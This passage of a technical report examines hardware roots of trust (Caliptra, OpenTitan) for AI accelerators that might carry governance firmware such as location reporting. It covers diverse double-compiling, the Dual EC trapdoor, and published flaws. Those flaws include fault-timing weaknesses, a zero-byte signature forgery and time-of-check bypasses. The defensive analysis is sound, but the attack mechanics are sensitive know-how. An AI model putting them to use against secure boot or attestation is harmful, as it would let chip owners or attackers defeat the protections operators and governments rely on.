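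Call the suspect compiler A, its published source S and the unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they produced it by using A to compile S. The tester first repeats that step to make sure that it gives A again, which a corrupted compiler can also do. Then the tester compiles S twice:

- T compiles S, producing a compiler B.
- B compiles S, producing a compiler C.

Comparing A with B reveals little, because different compilers produced them and their instructions therefore differ. But if A has not been tampered with, A and B both do exactly what S specifies, so they must give the same output when they compile the same source. Compiling S with A produces A, so compiling S with B should produce a C that matches A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's additions and T does not, C will lack them and will not match A.

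Wheeler used an automated prover to prove that, under certain assumptions, a match shows that A corresponds to S. T must understand the language in which S is written, and the compiler must always give the same output for the same input. T may be slow or even malicious in other ways, but it must contain no hidden code that affects this test. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

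An attacker could defeat the test by putting the same additions into T. But the attacker usually does not know which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can repeat the test with several compilers or write one in secret. Wheeler therefore compares a successful test to proof in a court of law rather than in mathematics. A successful test also shows only that the binary matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source to check whether it is malicious.

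### From compilers to chip design tools

The tools that turn RTL into a gate list work much like a compiler, and an attacker could corrupt them in the same way. A corrupted tool might recognise the circuit that checks firmware signatures and add a way to bypass it, leaving the published RTL clean. A tester could use diverse double-compiling to check the tool's own binary, then run the tool again on the RTL and compare the gate lists. This requires the tool's source code, which vendors of commercial chip design software do not normally publish.

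A full equivalent of Thompson's attack would need a chip that corrupts the design of later chips. Wheeler thinks this is much less likely, because hardware works at too low a level to easily detect what it is being used to design, and because anyone able to tamper with chips has simpler attacks available.

He believes the method could in theory extend to finished chips if a tester could compare them under an electron microscope. But real chips have small defects, so the comparison could show differences between chips that are the same in practice. Manufacturers also modify layouts during production without telling the designers, and contracts may forbid designers to see inside the blocks they buy. Even a successful comparison would apply only to the chip examined.

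### A published standard with unexplained constants

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) shows how a published design can still contain a trapdoor. It is a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers that nobody should be able to predict. Software uses such numbers as encryption keys. NIST standardized Dual EC in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, cite a NIST cryptographer's statements that the NSA had supplied the algorithm.

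The algorithm uses points on an elliptic curve, which has a rule for adding two points to get another. Adding a point P to itself until there are *s* copies gives *s*P. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from P and *s*P on the curves in the standard. The standard also fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses it to calculate two things:

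- the output, which is the x-coordinate of *s*Q
- the next secret number, which is the x-coordinate of *s*P

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. They see one output, work out the point *s*Q from its x-coordinate and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The x-coordinate of this point is the generator's next secret number, and they can use it to calculate every later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, so they may have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

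Such a pair is easy to create by choosing Q and *d* and calculating P, but an outsider cannot practically find *d* from P and Q. Some *d* exists for any pair of points on these curves, so a reader of the standard can prove that a trapdoor exists but cannot tell whether anyone knows *d*.

The designers could have removed this doubt by hashing a public phrase and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and the designers would have had no practical way to learn *d*. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a standard way and that he was not allowed to discuss that option publicly. The NSA later told the standards group that it had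 generated the points "in a secure, classified way", so users had to take its word, as they had with Skipjack.

A designer who generates a constant by hashing a phrase can still choose the phrase. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) lists a paper on how to manipulate curve standards. A designer who knows of a rare weakness could try many innocent-looking phrases until one produces a constant with that weakness. Trying many phrases would not reveal *d* for Dual EC, but the possibility of such a search is a reason to ask who chose the phrase and how many alternatives they had.

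Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, announced the possible trapdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Users could generate their own points, but NIST recommended against it and would certify only products that used the prescribed ones. RSA Security kept Dual EC as the default in a widely sold library, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to set that default.

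Bernstein and colleagues describe experiments that tested whether the trapdoor would work against real encrypted web connections. The researchers did not know *d* for the official points, so they replaced them with a pair whose *d* they knew. With 16 processors, they needed less than three seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA's library, and about three hours for the hardest case they tested with Microsoft's. Press reports in 2013 said that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. On their website, Project Bullrun, the researchers do not try to settle whether the weakness was deliberate.

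### Published, reviewed and proved

Dual EC was open to inspection, but this did not ensure that the people responsible for it understood it. In a draft of the related American standard, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". In March 2006 an outsider, the Norwegian researcher Kristian Gjøsteen, showed that the algorithm's output was more biased than its supporters had acknowledged, and two Dutch researchers improved his attack in May. NIST standardised the algorithm in June without fixing the bias.

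Certification did not replace careful review either. A certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library, had a bug that made its self-test fail whenever a user selected Dual EC. A buyer therefore needs to know who reviewed a design, what they looked for and what the vendor did about their findings. Even good reviewers can miss malicious code. Wheeler mentions the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent.

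A formal proof can go further than a review. It uses logic to show that a design has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers might prove, for example, that boot code never starts firmware with an invalid signature. But a proof covers only the property they choose. If they proved that a program follows the Dual EC standard exactly, the program would still contain the standard's trapdoor.

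A proof also depends on its assumptions. Wheeler discusses separately whether his conclusions follow from his assumptions and whether those assumptions describe the world well enough. An automated prover can settle only whether the conclusions follow. A proof about an accelerator's RTL assumes that the foundry built the chip the RTL describes.

If a vendor proved that its firmware sends exactly one location report a day, that would answer one of the data centre's main concerns. But the firmware could still hide other information in the report's random-looking numbers. To rule that out, the vendor would also have to prove something about how the chip generates those numbers.

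## Published designs: how Caliptra and OpenTitan work and which parts stay closed

Companies have begun to build two published roots of trust into products. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip designers place inside a data-centre processor. OpenTitan, in the form now on sale, is a small standalone chip that sits on the circuit board beside the processors it protects.

A separate security chip has to check firmware that travels over the board's wires. Someone with access to the board can attach a device to those wires that shows the security chip one file and gives the processor another. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says in version 2.0 of Caliptra's specification that an attacker with reasonable skill can do this, and that a block inside the processor is much harder to bypass. An accelerator's owner has physical access to the board, so a government that wanted reliable reports from the chip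 would prefer Caliptra's placement inside the processor.

### Who controls Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 within the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. In the Open Compute Project's announcement, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said they did so because low-level hardware security needed more transparency and consistency. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts the code.

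Anyone can attend the project's meetings, contribute code after signing a free agreement, and put the block in a chip. According to a 2025 presentation by CHIPS Alliance, only the four founders sit on the technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three of them can overrule the fourth. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra name. A European or Indian chip company could propose a change but not vote on it, and a foreign government may notice that all four voters are American.

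The RTL and firmware are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without having to publish the changes. A vendor could therefore alter the circuit that derives keys and keep the alteration secret without breaking the licence.

CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt the Caliptra code unmodified, and the trademark is meant to discourage changes. A product that uses the name for the full version 2.0 system must include the main components unchanged. But nobody can read the RTL of a finished chip, so a buyer who relies on the name is relying on the founders to police its use.

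### From a secret number to a set of keys

If the data centre's accelerators contain Caliptra, its small processor is among the first parts of each chip to start when the power comes on. Each chip has a secret 512-bit number, which the factory scrambled and stored in fuses. Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret with a separate key, derives the chip's first identity key from it and immediately clears the secret. The boot code can have the hardware sign data with the identity key but cannot read the key.

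The unscrambling key is built into the circuits, so every chip of the same class has the same key. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to treat such keys as having little value, because an attacker can read the key by taking apart a single chip whose loss would go unnoticed. The fuses matter more, and under the specification, reading them should require destroying the chip.

That priority also makes sense for location reports. A smuggler who wants an accelerator to appear to be in Singapore needs its key there and the working chip somewhere else, so the scheme fails if extracting the key ruins the chip. However, the specification's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package, and it leaves physical countermeasures to the company that builds the host chip.

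The first identity key is permanent, and the vendor signs a certificate for it in the factory. Caliptra also has a second identity, which the owner can change, to limit the damage if someone copies the factory secret before delivery. The data centre has the chip burn up to 256 bits of fresh randomness into further fuses. After a restart, Caliptra derives a new key from both the factory secret and this randomness, so a thief who has only the factory secret cannot reproduce it. The data centre records the new key and checks all later reports against it.

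Someone who has already stolen the factory secret could use it to certify a false second key, so CHIPS Alliance expects owners to program the fuses in a "clean room environment" and not to rely on the permanent identity alone. The number of fuse slots is also limited, so someone who buys a used accelerator may find none free and have to trust that the chip wasn't compromised earlier.

### Two signatures and a counter

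Caliptra next loads its own firmware, which has a small first stage and a larger runtime part that stays in use while the accelerator works. The firmware arrives with a table that contains the hash of each part. The specification sets out twelve steps for checking it, which come down to six:

1. Hash the vendor's public keys, which come with the firmware, and compare the result with a hash that the factory burned into fuses.
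2. Do the same for the owner's public keys, if the fuses hold a hash for them.
3. Make sure that the vendor's key is not on the chip's list of revoked keys.
4. Verify the vendor's signature and the owner's signature on the header that fixes the table.
5. Hash both parts of the firmware and compare the results with the table.
6. Compare the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses.

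Storing a hash instead of a key saves space. One of the newer keys Caliptra accepts is 2,592 bytes long, while its hash takes 48 bytes.

The owner's protection depends on the second step. If the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts whatever owner key arrives with the firmware and keeps it until the next cold start. A vendor could then make up an owner key and sign for both parties. Caliptra includes the owner key in its reports, so the data centre could discover the substitution afterwards but not prevent it.

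Once the data centre's hash is in the fuses, the vendor and the data centre can each veto firmware changes, which is close to what a negotiated agreement between two states would need. A government could not put new firmware on the chips by serving an order on the vendor alone, and the data centre could not remove a reporting function on its own.

The veto may not cover the program that reports location, though. In the specification's passive mode, Caliptra checks only its own firmware, and the host chip's boot code loads everything else under the vendor's rules. If the location program runs on the accelerator's management processor, the vendor could replace it without the data centre's signature.

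Version 2.0 added a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also checks the rest of the chip's firmware against a signed list before letting it run. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra authenticates this list with keys from its own firmware image. A careful buyer would ask the vendor to confirm that the list also needs the owner's signature.

The last step uses the rollback counter. The security version number is separate from the release number. The fuses must support a count of at least 64, which CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use sparingly.

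A buyer who fears a kill switch has reason to examine this counter. Anyone who could burn its fuses freely could raise the minimum version above every existing one, leaving Caliptra with no firmware it would accept. The specification requires host chips to control who can burn fuses in the field, to prevent someone from disabling chips this way, but leaves the design of that control to the vendor. A fuse setting can also turn off the rollback check, and Caliptra's certificates show whether this has happened.

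### A measurement worked through

Caliptra stores measurements in 32 registers of 384 bits each. It does not simply write a new measurement over an old one. It joins the two and hashes the result:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, but a toy version with a two-digit register and two-digit measurements shows the effect. The toy hash joins the old register value and the measurement, in that order, into one four-digit number, multiplies it by 37, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

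The register starts at 00, and the first piece of firmware has the measurement 12. Joining them gives 0012, and 12 × 37 = 444, which leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 97. The second piece has the measurement 52. Joining 56 and 52 gives 5652, and 5652 × 37 = 209,124, which leaves a remainder of 89 when divided by 97. Anyone who knows both measurements can repeat the calculation and expect the register to hold 89.

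If one bit of the first measurement changes, turning 12 into 13 (1100 into 1101 in binary), the first step gives 93 and the second gives 25. The register's final value is wrong even though the second piece of firmware is unchanged, because each new value depends on everything before it.

An attacker could beat the toy hash by working out a third measurement that brings 25 back to the expected value. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-384, the hash Caliptra uses. A real measurement is itself a hash, so it would already reveal the change.

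The register holds only the final value, so a checker also needs a log of the measurements in the order they were made. The checker repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. The log can be stored on an unprotected disk, because the result won't match if anyone deletes, alters or reorders an entry.

Caliptra records its current firmware version in one register and every version since the last cold start in another. The cumulative register is useful because Caliptra can switch to new firmware without a restart. If somebody with the necessary signatures installed a version that leaked data for an hour and then restored the usual one, the current register would return to its earlier value, but the cumulative register would still reflect the change. CHIPS Alliance works through a similar case and concludes that the bad version could not erase the evidence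 that it had run.

A loss of power clears that evidence. A data centre that wanted a full history would have to collect a report before every planned shutdown, and an unplanned shutdown would still erase the evidence of any switch made since the last report.

### The chain of certificates and the signed report

Each stage of start-up gets its own signing key, which depends on that stage's code. The boot code combines the owner-renewable secret with a hash of the first-stage firmware and the state of the chip's debugging features. It uses the result to derive a key pair for the first stage, then signs a certificate for that pair. The first stage does the same for the runtime firmware, without passing on its own secret. Altered firmware would have a different hash and therefore get a different key, so it could not sign reports as the original.

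The certificates form a chain. The vendor certifies the permanent identity, which certifies the owner-renewable one. That identity certifies the first stage, which certifies the runtime firmware, which certifies the key that signs reports. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra can boot and produce its chain of identities in less than 200 milliseconds.

When the data centre asks for a report, Caliptra returns a signed one with the certificates, the cumulative register and the log. The data centre must first confirm that the chip is genuine, then that the first stage is a version it trusts, and then that the runtime firmware is too. It can trust the cumulative register's value only after these checks, because the runtime firmware read the register and put its value in the report. Finally, it checks that Caliptra signed the random number sent with the request.

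### What version 2.1 added, and which accelerators contain Caliptra

Microsoft introduced Caliptra 2.1 at an Open Compute Project meeting in October 2025. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, compares the new version with 1.0 and so credits it with several features that arrived in between. The CHIPS Alliance roadmap places the full subsystem and ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in version 2.0. Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is also designed to resist quantum computers, and L.O.C.K., which manages the keys of self-encrypting storage drives. Neither addition makes much difference to whether an owner can trust governance firmware.

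Bryankel counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem, about 62 percent of which handle cryptography and keys. That is tiny compared with an AI accelerator but still a lot for a government laboratory to review, though the published tests should help. Work on version 2.2 includes wider testing of the cryptographic blocks and the processor core, according to a programme for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

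It is harder to tell which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance reports commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips, but names no models. It lists no such commitment from Nvidia, even though Nvidia helped found Caliptra and makes the accelerators that governments most want to control.

Google (2024) describes Caliptra as helping to build trust in the firmware of "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" (TPUs are Google's own AI accelerators), again without naming a model. The document may describe plans as well as installed hardware, which would weaken this evidence. It lists OpenTitan as a project used in Google's Titan security chips, yet 18 months later Google was still preparing to deploy OpenTitan in its data centres.

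AMD (2026) mentions secure boot, hardware protections and encrypted links between GPUs in its announcement of the MI400 accelerators, but not Caliptra, though a launch announcement could easily omit that detail. Axiado has built Caliptra into a product, but it is a server security chip, not an accelerator.

As of October 2026, no vendor seems to have publicly documented Caliptra in a named AI accelerator. A buyer could find out whether a particular product uses it by asking to see the certificate for the device's permanent identity, which the specification requires to include the words "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID".

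### OpenTitan's stages and its two authorities

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with partners including lowRISC, a British non-profit company that now maintains it. According to the project's timeline, the designers froze the RTL of the first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023 and sent the finished design for manufacture in November. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began production in February 2025.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the OpenTitan chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public, its first use in a commercial product. Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year. lowRISC (2026) confirms both points and adds that Caliptra already reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, so an error in a shared circuit could affect both designs. The chip company Rivos has manufactured Darjeeling, the OpenTitan project's version for use inside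 larger chips.

OpenTitan boots in stages, like Caliptra, but divides authority differently. Read-only boot code checks a second stage called the ROM extension. The ROM extension checks the first piece of the owner's code, which then loads the rest. The silicon creator, the company responsible for making the chip and giving it its first identity, signs the ROM extension. The silicon owner signs everything after it.

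The silicon owner is whoever holds the owner's signing keys, who may not be the person who has the device. In a Chromebook, the silicon owner is presumably Google, not the customer. A data centre operator that bought accelerators protected by OpenTitan chips would have to find out whether it was also getting the keys.

To transfer ownership of the chip, the current owner signs a command that unlocks it, and the new owner installs its own public keys. The ROM extension then accepts code that the new owner has signed. The chip also mixes a secret specific to each owner into the keys it derives, so the new owner cannot recover the old owner's keys. The creator's boot code and ROM extension stay in place throughout.

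Google presents ownership transfer as a way to "move away from co-signing", so that owners control their own update schedules. A Caliptra owner whose key is in the fuses can refuse the vendor's firmware but cannot replace it, while an OpenTitan owner can replace its part of the firmware without asking the creator.

OpenTitan's arrangement is plainly better for an ordinary customer, but if it were used for governance firmware, an owner could delete a licence check from the code it controls. To prevent this, the check would have to move to the creator's stage, where the owner could read it but not remove it. The owner would then depend on the creator again for the program it has most reason to distrust.

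### What is public and what is not

Bryankel says each release of Caliptra comes with its code, documentation, test cases and results. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on OpenTitan each night and exercise over 90 percent of the design by the usual coverage measures. Both projects keep their code in public repositories under the Apache 2.0 licence, so an outsider can rerun many of these tests.

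| Part | Caliptra | OpenTitan (Earl Grey) |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Public | Public |
| Read-only boot code | Public | Public |
| Firmware | Public reference code; vendor's own additions may be closed | Public reference code; owner's own code may be closed |
| Tests and documentation | Public | Public |
| Standard cells | Closed, from the foundry or a library supplier | Closed, from the foundry or a library supplier |
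| Memory, fuses and analogue parts | Closed, from the host chip's maker or its suppliers | Closed, with public models for simulation |
| Final layout | Closed | Closed |
| Loading of secrets and keys | Procedure partly public; factory systems closed | Procedure partly public; factory systems closed |
| Processors it protects | Usually closed | Usually closed |

Most of the closed items come from manufacturing. Foundries supply their cells and memory blocks under confidentiality agreements, and a chip's layout reveals much about both. A company that supports openness could therefore still be unable to publish its layout. The CHIPS Alliance specification explicitly excludes foundry blocks, analogue blocks, physical countermeasures and testing after manufacture.

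One of these parts, small but important, is the source of physical noise that Caliptra needs to generate random numbers, which the host chip's maker supplies. Someone who made the noise predictable might be able to guess secrets generated inside the chip, even if every line of the published RTL was correct. The weakness would be in an unpublished circuit, unlike Dual EC, which weakened random numbers through a published algorithm.

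Caliptra also has to rely on information from the host chip. Circuits outside Caliptra determine whether the accelerator is in its normal state or open for debugging, and debugging can give an operator access to data that is normally protected. Caliptra records and signs the state it receives, so if the host's circuits gave the wrong state, Caliptra would put a valid signature on a false record.

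The owner's key is another example. In passive mode, the host chip reads the key's hash from the fuses and passes it to Caliptra. If closed boot code left the hash out, Caliptra would behave as though the data centre had never set one. The certificate would show that the fuses appeared blank, so an attentive operator would notice. Subsystem mode depends less on the host chip because it includes open fuse and life-cycle controllers, though the physical fuses remain closed.

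### Why measuring closed firmware does not open it

Suppose the accelerator's main firmware is a closed file of 50 megabytes. An open root of trust identifies the file by a 48-byte measurement. The data centre can use this measurement to tell whether the file is the same as last week's, or the same as the one the vendor gave to another customer, but not to work out what the file does.

The firmware may even arrive encrypted, since Caliptra can decrypt firmware for the rest of the chip in subsystem mode. This is reasonable for a vendor with trade secrets, but it means the open block could help hide the reporting program from the chip's owner.

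In passive mode, the host chip's boot code hashes the next piece of firmware and sends the result to Caliptra, which stores it without seeing the firmware. The host chip could therefore send a false measurement. The threat model in version 2.1 of the CHIPS Alliance specification lists this threat but leaves the mitigation entry blank. A better version of Caliptra could not easily fix the problem, because something has to make the first measurement of the host's firmware, and in this mode that is a closed program in the host's read-only memory. In subsystem mode, Caliptra reads and hashes the management processor's firmware itself before allowing it to run.

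Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense propose, in the CHIPS Alliance summit programme, measuring each software package in a server's management firmware separately, instead of the whole image at once, and entering each package in a public transparency log. If accelerator vendors did the same, the data centre could see that only the location-reporting package had changed. It would still need that package's source to find out what the change was.

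## Security evaluations: what independent testers found in open roots of trust

Anyone can examine Caliptra or OpenTitan, but companies behind the two designs arranged the main professional tests. In August 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to look for flaws in version 0.9 of Caliptra. OpenTitan's partners later worked with a German laboratory that attacked finished chips.

### NCC Group's thirty days on Caliptra's firmware

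*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes a source code review of Caliptra's read-only boot code and both stages of its firmware. Two NCC consultants did the work in 30 person-days between 16 August and 14 September 2023. The RTL was out of scope, although the consultants looked at parts of it to understand the hardware.

Independent testers reported 26 findings in Caliptra: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One of the high-risk flaws involved a hashing circuit that Caliptra shared with the rest of the chip. Caliptra checked that it had control of the circuit before using it, but a malicious host chip could interfere between the two steps. Caliptra would then verify a clean firmware image and load a malicious one.

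The other high-risk flaw affected signed reports. Caliptra keeps a tree of records for the components it measures, and adding a branch could change the key it used to sign for a different branch. A report could then be signed with a different key from the one in its certificate.

The Caliptra team changed the code, and NCC retested it in October. NCC wrote in its summary that the team had correctly fixed every finding, but its table marks one informational finding as "Risk Accepted", meaning the team chose not to fix it.

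Thirty days was not enough for Kisliakov and colleagues to read everything closely. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, but it contains hundreds of "unsafe" blocks in which the programmer must prevent some of those errors instead. The reviewers say there were too many blocks to cover, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach. They also had to use an outdated edition of one specification, because the current draft was available only to members of the industry group that wrote it.

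### Making a chip skip a check

Microsoft also asked NCC to assess Caliptra's defences against fault attacks. In a fault attack, someone with physical access to the chip briefly disturbs it, for example with a dip in voltage or a laser pulse, so that the processor skips an instruction or misreads a value. If the processor skips the instruction that rejects a bad signature, it may run unsigned firmware.

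Caliptra's boot code used a counter to detect whether a fault had made the processor skip an important function. The code read the counter, waited for a random time and called the function, which added one to the counter. It then waited again, subtracted one and compared the result with the original value. If the two differed, the chip would stop. The random waits made it harder for an attacker to time the fault.

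The consultants found that the defence covered only functions the programmers had marked, and that the programmers had missed some critical ones. The defence also did not protect against faults that corrupt a value while the processor reads it from a fuse or register.

One double check was weaker than its source code suggested because the compiled program read the value twice before the random wait, instead of waiting between the readings. The readings were therefore a fixed number of clock cycles apart, so an attacker who could time one fault could time the next. The Caliptra team added another wait and comparison.

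Kisliakov and colleagues compare such software defences to whack-a-mole and recommend hardware ones, such as sensors that react to abnormal voltage. Software only lowers the success rate of each attempt, and the owner of several thousand accelerators can make many attempts.

### Reading a key from power consumption

A side-channel attack measures a physical property of the chip, such as its power use, while the chip runs normally. If a register changes from 0000 to 0111, three bits switch, which takes slightly more power than the one bit that switches when it changes from 0000 to 0001. Each measurement reveals very little, but an attacker can combine thousands of them to recover a key.

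Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, used correlation power analysis (CPA) to attack Adams Bridge, the Caliptra circuit that makes quantum-resistant signatures. The circuit multiplies secret numbers by numbers that an attacker can calculate from the finished signature. For each possible value of a secret number, the researchers predicted how many bits would switch during each signature and compared the predictions with the measured power. The correct value is the one whose predictions rise and fall with the measurements. Adams Bridge cleared its registers to erase secrets, which helped the attack, presumably because each register then started from a known value.

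The researchers used 10,000 measurements to recover some of the numbers that make up the secret key, with a 99.99 percent success rate. They argue that an attacker who obtained the whole key could forge Caliptra's certificates. They tested an unprotected version of the circuit on a reprogrammable chip, so a production chip might be harder to attack.

The usual countermeasure is masking, which splits each secret into random shares. To hold the number 9, a circuit might pick 4 at random and store 4 and 5. An attacker who measures only one share learns nothing about the 9. The circuit must keep the shares apart throughout the calculation, which is difficult for the newer signature schemes because they combine many kinds of operation.

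*Why "Adams Bridge" Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) examined version 1.0 of the circuit, which was partly masked. The masking protected a multiplication and the start of the next step, but the secret key passed through other parts of the circuit unmasked. Saarinen simulated the published RTL, counted the bits that switched in each clock cycle and ran about 11,000 traces. The switching clearly depended on the secret key, most of all when the circuit first loaded it. He did not recover a key, and he thought the circuit might be protected in practice because it moves many bits at once.

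Saarinen also reported a weakness in how Caliptra checked signatures. Because a fault can easily change a single yes-or-no result, the designers had Adams Bridge return 64 bytes, which the firmware compared with part of the signature. But the circuit returned 64 zero bytes when it rejected a signature early, so a forger could make the comparison succeed by putting zeros in that part of the signature. The Caliptra team added a firmware check for this in March 2025 and promised in May to document it. Saarinen suspected that a fault could skip the new check too, but he didn't have suitable hardware to test this.

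Caliptra 2.1 contains a newer version of the circuit, Adams Bridge 2.0, which CHIPS Alliance says has side-channel countermeasures. Neither academic result applies directly to that version, so a buyer would want someone to repeat the measurements on a production chip that contains it.

### OpenTitan in a German laboratory

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research, tested both early engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how its staff exposed the silicon by etching and milling, then found the important circuits from the faint light that working transistors emit. They measured side channels and tried to cause faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. Their targets included the main processor, the memory and the cryptographic circuits. lowRISC supplied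 special firmware for the tests.

Fraunhofer AISEC's results are much vaguer than NCC's. *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* mentions "several hardening measures" that will benefit future chips. Neither account lists the flaws or says how serious they were, who paid for the work or how long it took. The institute collaborated with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has since joined the project as its official testing partner, so it had reasons to be tactful. But the tests are in a public catalogue, and another laboratory with the right equipment could buy a chip and repeat them.

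The institute worked at a site certified to the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. That certificate covers the laboratory, not OpenTitan. An open design can lower a chip's grade in a Common Criteria evaluation. Laboratories give each attack points for the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it requires, and a chip earns a better grade if all the attacks on it score highly. In Saarinen's example, an attack scores 28, in the "moderate" range of 25 to 30, including four points for sensitive design information. If the vendor had published the design, the attack would score 24 and fall into the range below.

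### Flaws disclosed in 2026

In June 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed that its firmware misread the result of one of its checks. According to *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (Caliptra, 2026), an attacker with high privileges could load unverified firmware onto the chip's management processor during an update performed without a restart. If a location-reporting program ran on that processor, the attacker could use this flaw to replace it. Nvidia's security researchers found the flaw, and versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fix it.

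A flaw disclosed in August is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on attestation. *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (Caliptra, 2026) explains that compromised firmware on the management processor could alter Caliptra's own firmware after Caliptra had verified it but before it was in place. Caliptra would then keep reporting the hash of the clean version. An attacker would need considerable access first, and the project rated the flaw's severity 5.6 out of 10. Version 2.1.2 fixes the flaw, but chips already made with version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 would keep it because it is in the read-only boot code. Like the hashing flaw that NCC found in 2023, it lets an attacker exploit a gap between checking something and using it.

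The project disclosed at least two more flaws on the same dates. Caliptra's *AES-256-GCM Authentication Tag Does Not Cover First Ciphertext Blocks* (2026) describes one that left part of some encrypted data unprotected against changes. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes the other, which let a debug permit for one chip unlock a different chip, but only someone with access to the vendor's signing service could exploit it.

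In May, Caspia Technologies (2026) claimed to have found far more flaws, with 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings in Caliptra's RTL, which has over 300,000 lines. Caspia sells the automated tool that produced the findings and announced them in a press release about the tool's new features. It gave details of only one type of flaw, in which the codes for a controller's states are too similar. For example, if "locked" is 01 and "unlocked" is 11, a fault that flips a single bit can unlock the controller.

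The concern is plausible because NCC had recommended codes that differ in several bits, and the Caliptra team had opened a task in 2023 to improve its own codes. But a tool can flag a design rule violation without showing that anybody could exploit it. None of the four flaws disclosed in June and August concerns state codes, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim. Caspia Technologies said it was sharing its results with industry contacts. A buyer should not count the 60 as known flaws until someone publishes the results in enough detail to check.

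### Whether open designs get more scrutiny

Five groups have announced results on Caliptra in about three years: NCC, the Florida Atlantic researchers, Saarinen, Caspia and Nvidia's team. IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E* (2026) mentions ongoing assessment work by another security company, and Microsoft reports formal verification by outside firms. Published sources document at least 28 fixes: 25 from NCC's review, one after Saarinen's report and two for the bypasses disclosed in 2026.

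Caliptra has received real scrutiny, some of it from people whom no vendor had hired, but the amount is modest for a block that its founders want in every data-centre chip. A company that helped found the project paid for the 30 days that produced most of the fixes. Vendors of closed designs rarely publish what their reviewers find, so these figures cannot show that Caliptra gets more attention than closed roots of trust. Buyers can, however, look up Caliptra's flaws, see how the project repaired them and judge whether the repairs were adequate.

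### Review without publication: S.A.F.E.

In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project created the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme for firmware whose source code vendors will not publish. An approved reviewer reads the code and issues a short signed report. The first approved reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, and others have joined since.

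Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, set out the steps. The vendor commissions the review and hands over its design documents. The reviewer works out what an attacker might want and then examines the product at one or more of three levels:

- individual components, mainly by reading the firmware's source
- the boundaries between components that should not trust each other
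- resistance to physical attacks, including faults and side channels

The vendor receives a detailed private report, fixes the problems it chooses to and asks for a retest. No product passes or fails. The vendor then decides whether to publish the short report, which it must do to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* says the short report identifies the firmware by its hash and gives each finding a severity score, but leaves out the names of functions and modules.

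If an accelerator attests to the hash in a review report, the data centre operator knows that a named company has reviewed that exact firmware, which public source code alone does not guarantee. But the operator must trust a reviewer that the vendor selected and paid. If no report is published, the operator cannot tell whether the vendor never asked for a review or disliked the result. Every update also needs a new review.

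For governance firmware, the biggest limitation of S.A.F.E. is that it was designed to find vulnerabilities. A program that sends the chip's location to a foreign government, as its vendor intended, would probably not count as one. Public source code would let the government of the country hosting the data centre choose its own reviewers to search for such a program.

AMD is the clearest example of an AI chip maker taking part in OCP-SAFE. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, says AMD was among the first to prototype publishing a short report, for its MI300X accelerator. Intel and the memory maker SK hynix also joined at the start. The launch announcements do not name Nvidia as a participant, though it may have commissioned reviews since.

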